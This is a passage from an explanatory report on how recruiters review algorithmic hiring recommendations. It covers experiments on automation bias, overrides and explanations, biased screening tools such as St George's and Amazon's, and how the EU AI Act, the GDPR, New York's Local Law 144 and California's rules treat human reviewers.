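where $a_i$ is the applicant's value to the firm, $b_i$ is whatever else attracts her to him, and $k$ is the weight she gives it. The second term can also represent an honest mistake, such as overconfidence in her impression from an interview. Managers make more exceptions both when they have better private information and when $k$ is larger, but only the second makes their hires worse. The poor results therefore suggest that bias or mistakes played a part. They do not show that managers lacked useful information.

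An invented example shows how good overrides can disappear in a bad average. Suppose that a test underrates group B but works well for group A, and a manager makes 100 exceptions:

| Exceptions | Number | Days in the job compared with the applicant passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants she happened to like | 80 | 20 fewer |
| Group B applicants whom the test underrated | 20 | 30 more |
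| All | 100 | 10 fewer |

If the firm banned exceptions, its hires would stay longer on average, but it would lose 20 good decisions about the group the test treats worst. Hoffman and colleagues did not study whether their test was biased against any group, so nobody knows whether their data contain such a pattern.

Some of the exceptions may not have been overrides. The data recorded whom a firm hired but not whom it offered a job. If every green applicant declined an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. The result held among vacancies with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such mistaken cases were less likely, but some may remain.

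They also compared hires who were exceptions with applicants whom the manager had passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with the red applicants hired before them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is stronger evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, especially those for red applicants. It still compares averages, and it includes only passed-over applicants who were available later and whom the firm then hired.

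The managers in this study worked in human resources and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who hire for their own teams, or for jobs that need more skill, may have more useful private information.

### A field experiment with a CV-screening algorithm

Managers decided when to make exceptions in the study of job tests, whereas *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment that randomized whether an algorithm could overrule the people who screened CVs. A large company had trained the algorithm on past applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would receive an offer. It scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged around 800 candidates with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random half of these candidates automatically got an interview.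 The screeners decided about the other half as usual, without knowing the algorithm's recommendations.

When screeners judged the flagged candidates alone, they interviewed about 50% of them. In the automatic group, about 80% were interviewed and the rest had withdrawn. The 30-point difference is made up of candidates whom the algorithm would interview and the screeners would reject. About 37% of these candidates passed the interview, a higher rate than among candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners selected, and they were more likely to accept an offer. The interviewers did not know who had selected each candidate, so they couldn't favour the algorithm's choices. The gains came mostly from candidates without the usual credentials, such as a prestigious college or a referral. The algorithm also selected more women and members of racial minorities.

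A 37% pass rate means that 63% failed the interview. By that measure, the screeners were right to reject most of the candidates on whom they and the algorithm disagreed, although they were still wrong too often. Whether the company gained overall depends on how the cost of an extra interview compares with the value of a good engineer. The experiment also tested only candidates the algorithm approved, so it provides no evidence about suitable people whom the algorithm scored below 10%.

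The company also asked the screeners about the candidates who had automatically received an interview, and told them that the algorithm had suggested it. The screeners did not know how the algorithm worked or how accurate it was, but they agreed with it in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged candidates without knowing its choice. If they would otherwise have rejected 40% of these candidates, knowing the algorithm's choice more than halved their rejections.

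This resembles automation bias, but the candidate would get the interview whatever the screeners answered, so some may have agreed just to avoid a pointless argument. Cowgill also found that adding the screeners' ratings of these candidates to the algorithm's score did not improve predictions of who would pass. The screeners gave these ratings after learning the algorithm's choice, so the ratings may not reflect their independent judgment.

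The screeners could not bypass the algorithm, so the experiment cannot show when they would have. It covers one employer and one type of job, and the 2020 draft leaves some comparisons blank.

### Why one algorithm reduced bias and another copied it

Cowgill explains how an algorithm can learn from biased decisions and still be less biased than the people who made them. If recruiters usually reject graduates of little-known colleges but are inconsistent, a few get interviews. When those few do well, the algorithm can learn that such candidates are better than recruiters thought. If recruiters reject them every time, the algorithm has no interview results to learn from and reproduces the bias. Predicting past decisions very closely may therefore be a bad sign, because it can mean that recruiters were consistently biased.

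*A blot on the profession*, a 1988 editorial by Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson in the *British Medical Journal*, describes a program of this second kind at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The school developed it in the 1970s to take over the first screening of applicants, and staff adjusted it until its gradings agreed with the selection panel's 90% to 95% of the time. The panel had been marking down women and people with names that did not sound European, so the program did the same. The application form did not state an applicant's race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

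Staff had little reason to suspect a fault in the program because it imitated the panel so well. It remained in use until December 1986, when two senior lecturers reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced race discrimination law at the time. The commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of the school's roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview because of their sex or ethnic background.

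Interviewers at St George's saw only applicants who had passed the first screening, so they could reject someone the program had approved but could not reinstate someone it had wrongly rejected. The lecturers who reported the program examined how it treated whole groups, which an individual interviewer could not do. The case is direct evidence that an institution relied on a biased tool for years, but it contains no evidence that staff bypassed the program for particular applicants.

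Amazon abandoned its tool at an earlier stage. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in October 2018 that a team at the company had been building software since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015, the team had realised that the software did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club.

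Amazon's engineers made the software neutral to those terms, but they could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually disbanded the team. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Neither account shows whether any recruiter noticed the bias or ignored the star ratings for particular women. The engineers found the bias by examining the software, and the company decided to stop using it.

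## Which changes to the task help reviewers catch biased advice

The lecturers at St George's and the engineers at Amazon found bias by examining how software treated whole groups, but a recruiter usually reviews one application at a time. Researchers have tried to help people question the advice on individual cases with warnings, delays and explanations. Employers can also look for bias across many decisions without changing how each one is made.

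### Three changes to a hiring dashboard

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested three changes to the task on 93 people at an Austrian university, 90% of them full-time students. Each participant played an HR professional and filled two posts, choosing five of ten applicants for each within ten minutes. A dashboard rated every applicant's suitability, and the researchers had put three mistakes in each set of ten. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' own pages from the overview.

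About a third of the participants read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all relevant information before deciding. Another third read that they were responsible for the decision, that the law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. The rest received only basic instructions.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
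|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first post (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second post (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of the decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first post, warned participants opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as those with basic instructions (p = 0.03). For the second post, that difference was no longer significant, but they spent 32 seconds instead of 15 on transcripts of the applicants' chatbot interviews. They did not choose significantly more suitable applicants for either post, although they rated their decisions higher. That rating partly measures effort, because two of its four questions were about whether participants had considered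 all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments.

There is no sign that the warning slowed participants down. The average times for everything beyond the overview page add up to 231 seconds with the warning and 310 without it for the first post, and to 337 and 344 for the second. Individual times varied widely, so these figures don't show that the warning saved time either. Warned participants seem to have opened more pages and spent less time on each.

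People who were reminded of their responsibility agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but they didn't check it more or make better choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated anyway, which may have made everyone feel responsible. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result.

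The third change was to how much the dashboard condensed its data. Half the participants saw a single matching percentage for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with separate ratings spent 75 seconds longer on the overview page for the first post and 43 seconds longer for the second, but they did no more checking on the other pages and made no better choices. They may have needed the extra time just to read thirty ratings instead of ten. Kupfer and colleagues advise employers to avoid highly condensed scores, but their results barely support this advice.

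The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group chose on average more than four suitable applicants out of five. People who opened more of the detailed pages made better choices (r = 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second). Extra checking might therefore help with harder choices, though the correlation could also arise because thorough people are better judges.

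None of the dashboard's mistakes depended on an applicant's sex or ethnicity. But a tool that fails to recognise degree titles from one country would underrate many applicants from that country. A recruiter who opened those applicants' pages and knew the titles could correct each mistake without noticing the pattern.

Kupfer and colleagues also propose planting deliberate errors in a tool's output and telling users when they miss one. They did not test this, but they cite process-control experiments in which people who had encountered errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. An employer would have to keep the planted errors from affecting real applicants' results.

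### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer can read a warning and still accept every recommendation. *Cognitive forcing* changes the procedure so that she has to stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

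The researchers tried three forcing designs. One made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the last made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
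|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design gave more than three times as many correct answers as people with immediate advice, but still did much worse than people with no AI. Accuracy across all meals was nearly the same with a forcing design as with immediate advice, so people with a forcing design must have rejected some good advice too. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing design.

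This trade-off would affect groups of applicants differently if the tool were biased. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers in hiring behave exactly like these participants, and that the tool is right about 90% of group A and 65% of group B:

| Correct decisions | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Forcing design | 63% | 53% | 10 points |

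An employer that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that the forcing design did not help, even though it narrowed the gap by more than a third.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine experiment, people under time pressure followed fewer bad recommendations if they decided first, but they took longer over each puzzle. The 30-second wait would add two and a half hours to a review of 300 applications, and recruiters might not use that time to consider the applications.

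Users may also resist these designs. Participants found them more complex than immediate advice, and they handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked least. The designs may also help some people more than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking followed 77% of wrong suggestions without forcing and 57% with it. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But with forcing, both groups found the right ingredient much more often when the AI was wrong.

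Having reviewers decide before they see the tool's advice cannot help applicants the tool has already removed. It also leaves reviewers' own prejudices in place, and a tool with the same bias will seem to confirm their judgement. Judging by Vicente and Matute's experiments, practising without the tool beforehand is not enough for recruiters either.

However, if reviewers decide before seeing the tool's advice, the employer can store their first and final decisions and see how often the advice changed their minds, and for which groups of candidates.

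### Whether explanations help people correct unfair advice

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether explanations help people recognise and correct unfair recommendations, as many researchers and policymakers have hoped. The 600 participants, all members of the public, read 14 short biographies, each with a recommendation from an AI, and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Six recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

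All participants saw the same recommendations. One group got no explanation, another saw highlights on job-related words that had influenced the AI, such as "research", and the rest saw highlights on words associated with gender, including pronouns and words like "husband". The researchers could vary the highlights without changing the recommendations because they had trained two models on different vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

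Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations changed how the errors were distributed between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did male professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, while job-related ones widened it.

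Gendered highlights narrowed the gap because they made participants more willing to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. Participants also mistook more male professors for teachers. In hiring, the equivalent would be rejecting fewer suitable women, advancing more unsuitable women and rejecting more suitable men. An employer might accept this trade-off to offset a known bias, but its reviewers would be no better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

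Participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5 when the highlights were gendered and 3.5 when they were job-related. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest, but the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides was about the same in both groups. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that override rates differed by 4.5 percentage points between the two kinds of highlight.

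A vendor can therefore easily make a biased tool look fair by building explanations that show only job-related features, and recruiters may then override the tool less often. People who saw explanations also took longer to finish the survey, about 12.5 minutes instead of 10, though they spent part of the extra time on additional questions about fairness.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that explanations have often failed to help people rely on algorithmic advice appropriately, and that many studies found they made reliance worse.

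### Telling reviewers how the tool treats groups

An explanation of one recommendation may show that a feature counted against an applicant without showing that the feature stands in for sex or race. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in lending. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. Some profiles showed the applicant's gender. Others showed the university instead, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges.

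After ten profiles, the researchers told participants that the model's favourable predictions for men and women did not meet an 80% parity threshold, similar to the four-fifths rule. Some participants also learned how closely each university was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more profiles.

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the profile showed gender, but not when it showed a university. In both cases, people with explanations agreed more with the model's biased predictions. When participants learned about both the bias and the link between gender and women's colleges, they recognised the unfairness more often and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. Learning about the bias alone also helped participants who had explanations.

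This is some of the best evidence that information about a tool's overall pattern can help people make individual decisions, but the study was about lending, not hiring. It also compared the same people before and after they all heard something about bias, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Goyal and colleagues could state the bias exactly because they had created it, but an employer would have to measure it first.

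A parole study gives weaker support for a similar idea. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice beside a display of the AI's ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the display than when they decided alone, but the improvement over AI advice without the display was marginal. The researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the displayed bias at random, so participants had no real bias to catch. The display may have worked only by reminding them of fairness.

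Reviewers can also see statistics about the applicants themselves. *BiasEye* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a screening system for admissions and recruitment that shows where the open application stands in its group and lets reviewers revisit their decisions on a summary page. In a test with 20 people, the system made them more aware of their biases and more confident in their decisions, but it also took more mental effort. It was designed to address reviewers' own inconsistency, such as judging an average applicant harshly after a brilliant one, rather than to expose a biased tool. However, a similar summary page could compare a tool's scores across groups.

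### Fifty decisions in one table

Participants in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment raised Turkish applicants' scores one by one, but most did not recognise that the tool was biased. To see why single files can hide a pattern, suppose that 25 women and 25 men apply for a job and all of them meet the listed requirements. The tool rejects a woman who was out of work for a year. The recruiter finds this reasonable, and nothing in the woman's file tells her that the tool recommended a man with the same gap. She could go through every rejection this way and find a plausible reason each time. A table of all fifty, with invented numbers, looks different:

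| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 25 | 25 |
| Tool recommends | 10 | 18 |
| Recruiter reinstates after the tool's rejection | 1 of 15 | 3 of 7 |
| Recruiter rejects despite the tool's recommendation | 2 of 10 | 1 of 18 |
| Go on to an interview | 9 | 20 |

The tool recommends 40% of the women and 72% of the men, a difference unlikely to arise by chance ($z=2.28$). After the recruiter's changes, 36% of the women and 80% of the men get an interview, so the impact ratio falls from 0.56 to 0.45.

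An *override log* makes this analysis possible by recording what the tool recommended, what the reviewer decided and why. The recruiter overrode the tool seven times in fifty decisions, and five of those overrides favoured men. An employer that counted only overrides might mistake this for careful oversight. Seven overrides are too few to judge her by, so the employer would need to keep the log for many vacancies. The log should also record whether she opened the recommendation, because otherwise the employer can't distinguish overriding from bypassing.

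*Outcome monitoring* compares the last row of the table between groups. It measures the combined result of the tool, the overrides and any bypassing. Much of the data already exists, but the employer also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants do not state this.

Fifty applicants can reveal only a large bias. With 25 people in each group and about half of them successful, a gap in success rates has to reach roughly 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. A 10-point gap would need about 190 people in each group. The employer can combine vacancies to reach that number, but only for similar jobs screened by the same model, because disparities in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

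Everyone in the example met the requirements, but in a real pool the gap might reflect differences in suitability, so the employer also needs to know how many good applicants it rejected. It can draw a random sample of rejected files from each group, remove the tool's scores and mix in some files of successful applicants. A second reviewer then judges all the files without knowing the earlier results. Ideally, this reviewer has never used the tool and so cannot have learned its bias.

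Suppose the second reviewer considers 30% of the rejected women and 10% of the rejected men suitable. That difference could still be chance with 20 files from each group ($z=1.58$), but it is statistically significant with 40 from each ($z=2.24$). Reviewing those 80 files at six minutes each takes eight hours, plus the time for the successful applicants' files. Unlike a prompt on an open file, this check covers applicants whom the tool left off the shortlist and nobody thought to look for. It costs less than hiring rejected applicants at random, but it depends on the second reviewer's judgement and may reproduce any prejudice she shares with the tool.

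Nobody appears to have published a hiring experiment testing whether any of these three checks makes later decisions fairer. Each check can reveal a gap, but someone then has to find the cause and act on it.

### What the Joint Research Centre proposed

Gaudeul and colleagues made similar proposals after their experiment at the Joint Research Centre. They drew on follow-up interviews with professionals, a workshop with 14 researchers on fair AI and another with eight policymakers. The experiment tested only one proposal in the table, making the tool fair. A dash means there appears to be no close test elsewhere.

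| Proposal | Tested by Gaudeul and colleagues? | Closest evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Make the tool itself fair | Yes: it reduced gender bias but not nationality bias | – |
| Review overrides for bias | No | – |
| Monitor final outcomes | No | – |
| Tell reviewers whether their decisions were right | No | In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback helped students distinguish good from bad advisers |
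| Give guidance on when to override | No | In Goyal and colleagues' lending experiment, people decided more fairly after learning about the model's bias |
| Train reviewers in fairness | No | In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an implicit association test did not significantly change responses to biased tools |
| Let reviewers add relevant information | No | – |

The professionals asked for feedback and for guidance on overriding. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people should base overrides on things that only a human can judge. Under such a rule, a recruiter could reinstate an applicant because of what he said in an interview, but not because she gives his exam results less weight than the tool does. Reviewers would still disagree about what only a human can judge.

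### Correcting the tool instead

Correcting a biased tool benefits all applicants at once, while helping reviewers resist it takes time on each application. Buçinca and colleagues' results support correcting the tool. When the AI was wrong, immediate advice lowered participants' accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered only 19 of those points. Preventing the wrong advice would have helped about twice as much, at least in that task.

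But correcting a tool can be difficult. Gaudeul and colleagues tried a standard set of bias-reduction methods but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. They removed both characteristics from the model instead, and the reported accuracy of the hiring version fell from 91% to 85%. Removing gender doesn't remove features that stand in for it, such as attendance at a women's college, so the employer still has to check how the corrected tool treats women.

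Reviewers can also override a fair tool unfairly, as German professionals did when they continued to prefer German applicants. In the example with fifty applicants, suppose the vendor corrects the tool so that it recommends 14 of the 25 women and 14 of the 25 men. If the recruiter overrides it at the same rates as before, about 12 women and 18 men will get an interview. The correction nearly halves the gap, from 44 percentage points to 24, but the impact ratio is still only 0.67. An audit of the tool alone would not detect the remaining gap, and with only fifty decisions the gap is no longer statistically significant ($z=1.73$), so the employer would have to keep recording overrides and outcomes after the correction.

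## What the law expects of a human reviewer

Suppose an employer gives a recruiter 300 applications, each with a match score, and tells her she may overrule any score. She has four hours, or 48 seconds per application. She invites 30 people and rejects the other 270, many after a glance at the score and the top of the CV. She made every decision herself and had the power to decide otherwise. Several laws treat human review like hers as a safeguard, but they differ in how much she has to do for it to count, and they barely address whether she has to catch any of the tool's mistakes.

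### The AI Act's capable reviewer

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in employment and education as *high-risk*. It divides responsibility for them between the *provider*, who develops or sells the tool, and the *deployer*, who uses it, such as an employer. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the provision on human oversight as amended in July 2026. Under this provision, the provider must supply the tool in a way that lets reviewers understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to override the tool by disregarding or reversing its output, or bypass it by deciding not to use it in a particular case.

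A reviewer who did all this well would catch many mistakes, but the article governs how the provider designs and supplies the tool. The employer's own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, are more modest. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool operates, tell applicants that it is using such a system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Otherwise, it can largely organise oversight as it likes. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume that an organisational chart is enough to document their oversight.

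*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for not requiring that reviewers have enough time. The recruiter with 300 applications has authority, and her employer may have trained her. A court could decide that 48 seconds per application falls short of the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time.

Employers who control the logs that the tool generates automatically must keep them for at least six months. Article 26 does not require these logs to show what the reviewer decided or whether she opened the recommendation. Six months may also be too short to learn how well the people she hired are doing.

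### Who has to prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty to address automation bias on the wrong party, the provider, or at least on only one of the right parties. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer controls the reviewer's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much she checks. They think the employer's duty to assign competent people can be read to include making them aware of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it.

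Providers may also think the duty only requires them to display a notice. The warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not significantly improve people's choices, so a notice could satisfy the narrowest reading of the law without making any difference to applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also see a risk that a provider trying to show it has prevented automation bias will design the tool to make reviewers doubt its output, which could lead them to override good advice as well as bad.

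The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) approaches the problem from the reviewer's side. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published it to correct mistaken assumptions about oversight. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues, which are useful for comparison with the Act:

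| Condition | What the AI Act requires | What it does not spell out |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has the means to intervene | The provider must enable her to override the tool | Enough time to do so |
| She has the relevant information | The provider must enable her to understand the tool's limits | How often it is wrong about this employer's applicants |
| She is free to disagree | The employer must give her authority | Protection from targets or managers that discourage overrides |
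| She intends to reduce the risks to those affected | No direct equivalent | Any check on her own prejudices |

A reviewer's formal authority to override an algorithm may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, but the TechDispatch reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A recruiter whose manager tracks how many files she closes could be in a similar position.

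The TechDispatch also cites Gaudeul and colleagues' study as evidence that reviewers put their company's interests before fairness. That finding is weaker than the paper suggests, because it comes mainly from the follow-up interviews rather than the experiment.

### How anyone would prove a breach

One bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer lacked awareness, because awareness is a state of mind. She may have rejected a suitable woman because the score was low, or she may have read the CV and made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier note that demonstrating a psychological bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and that re-enacting an employer's review process as an experiment would often cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

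Time stamps are ambiguous evidence of whether a recruiter deferred to the score. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who had no tool spent about 20 seconds on each application, so a log showing 48 seconds per file would not establish deference. Spending far less time on low scorers than on high scorers would be stronger evidence, although weak applications may also take less time to judge.

It is also hard to establish what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and the tool selects three women and four men. The impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the provider has promised at least 0.8, the reviewer has numerical evidence that something is wrong, but she may still conclude that the selection was fair. She may well be right, because with groups this small the gap is far from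 statistically significant ($z=0.47$). The provider's threshold does not settle the legal question either, because courts applying EU discrimination law have so far relied less on statistics than on the context of the case.

### What applies before December 2027

Employers do not yet have to meet the duties in Articles 14 and 26. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has moved the start date for high-risk systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

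A more general duty already applies, but the Omnibus has weakened it. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI had sufficient *AI literacy*, the knowledge to use it sensibly. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An employer could comply by offering the recruiter a short course, even if she learned nothing about the tool's errors.

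Another change could help employers find bias. Data protection law treats applicants' ethnicity as especially sensitive, which makes it harder to compare outcomes between ethnic groups. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Omnibus extends an exception that allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias, so that it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary and safeguards must be in place. But the Omnibus does not require providers and deployers to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

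Some tools may avoid the high-risk rules even after 2027. The Act lets providers decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give a tool influence that nobody intended. The exemption is unlikely to cover most CV scorers, because it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring someone's suitability for a job will usually count as profiling. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue the final version.

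### When a reviewer's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to hiring, generally prohibits decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer whose recruiter clicks "reject" can argue that the article does not apply, because a human made the decision.

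In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidance that limits this argument. Corrêa and colleagues explain that it calls for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, rather than a "token gesture". The recruiter with 300 applications has the authority, but it is harder to say whether she exercised it over the 270 people she rejected.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a lending case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if a person had the power to decide otherwise, as long as that person relied decisively on an automated score. They conclude that an employer could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If the same reasoning applies to hiring, many of the recruiter's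 rejections could fall under Article 22.

The TechDispatch similarly recommends, as good practice, that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and apply effective oversight. Heavy reliance is hard to identify. In one of the paper's examples, an external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure does not measure how often officers would have reached the same conclusion alone.

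The answer affects applicants' rights under Article 22. When an employer makes a solely automated decision under the exception for contracts or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If a court accepts the recruiter's glance at the file as real involvement, the people she rejected lose those rights. An employer that uses a nominal reviewer can therefore leave applicants with fewer rights than one that openly lets the software decide.

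The EU may change Article 22. The Commission has proposed moving away from the general prohibition and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian labour interests in Brussels. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped this proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. They will start talks with the European Parliament once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new text takes effect, the existing one applies.

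### Discretion as a way out in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The audit includes impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool with a poor ratio or to have a human reviewer.

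A reviewer can nevertheless determine whether the law applies, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules recognise three such uses:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

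The law applies if an employer gives the match score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, it can argue that the law no longer applies, although the score may still influence how the recruiter reads the CV and which questions she asks. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment also made the final decisions, and most of their choices still followed the severely biased tools.

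Employers are the first to judge whether the law covers them, and outsiders can rarely check that judgement. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without these documents on its website may have broken the law, used no algorithmic hiring tool, or concluded that its tool fell outside the law's definition.

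### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software that many large US employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was turned down every time. He sued the company for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In his complaint, he cited a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, as a sign that no person had reviewed his application.

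Workday argued that it does not make its customers' hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco still let Mobley pursue the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed as a collective action on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

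Those rulings decided which claims could go forward, not whether the software discriminates or whether employers relied on it. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable even if its customers make the final decision. The evidence would then have to show what reviewers did with the recommendations, and employers' records often leave that unclear.

### California's two definitions

California has two sets of rules, and a human reviewer has a different effect under each. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply employment discrimination law to any computational process that makes a hiring decision or facilitates a human one. An employer therefore can't avoid them by leaving the decision to a recruiter. The employer must keep the relevant data for four years, and a court may consider whether it tested the tool for bias. The regulations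 give employers a reason to look for bias, but don't require them to show that their reviewers can recognise it.

The state's privacy regulations cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using such tools have until January 2027 to comply. To keep a tool outside the regulations, a reviewer must know how to interpret its output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test describes the reviewer's work more precisely than New York's does. The recruiter with 300 applications would probably fail it for anyone she rejected on the score alone. She would pass if she read each CV and considered the score, even if she repeated the tool's mistakes, because the test doesn't measure how well her review works.

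### Does oversight protect candidates or employers?

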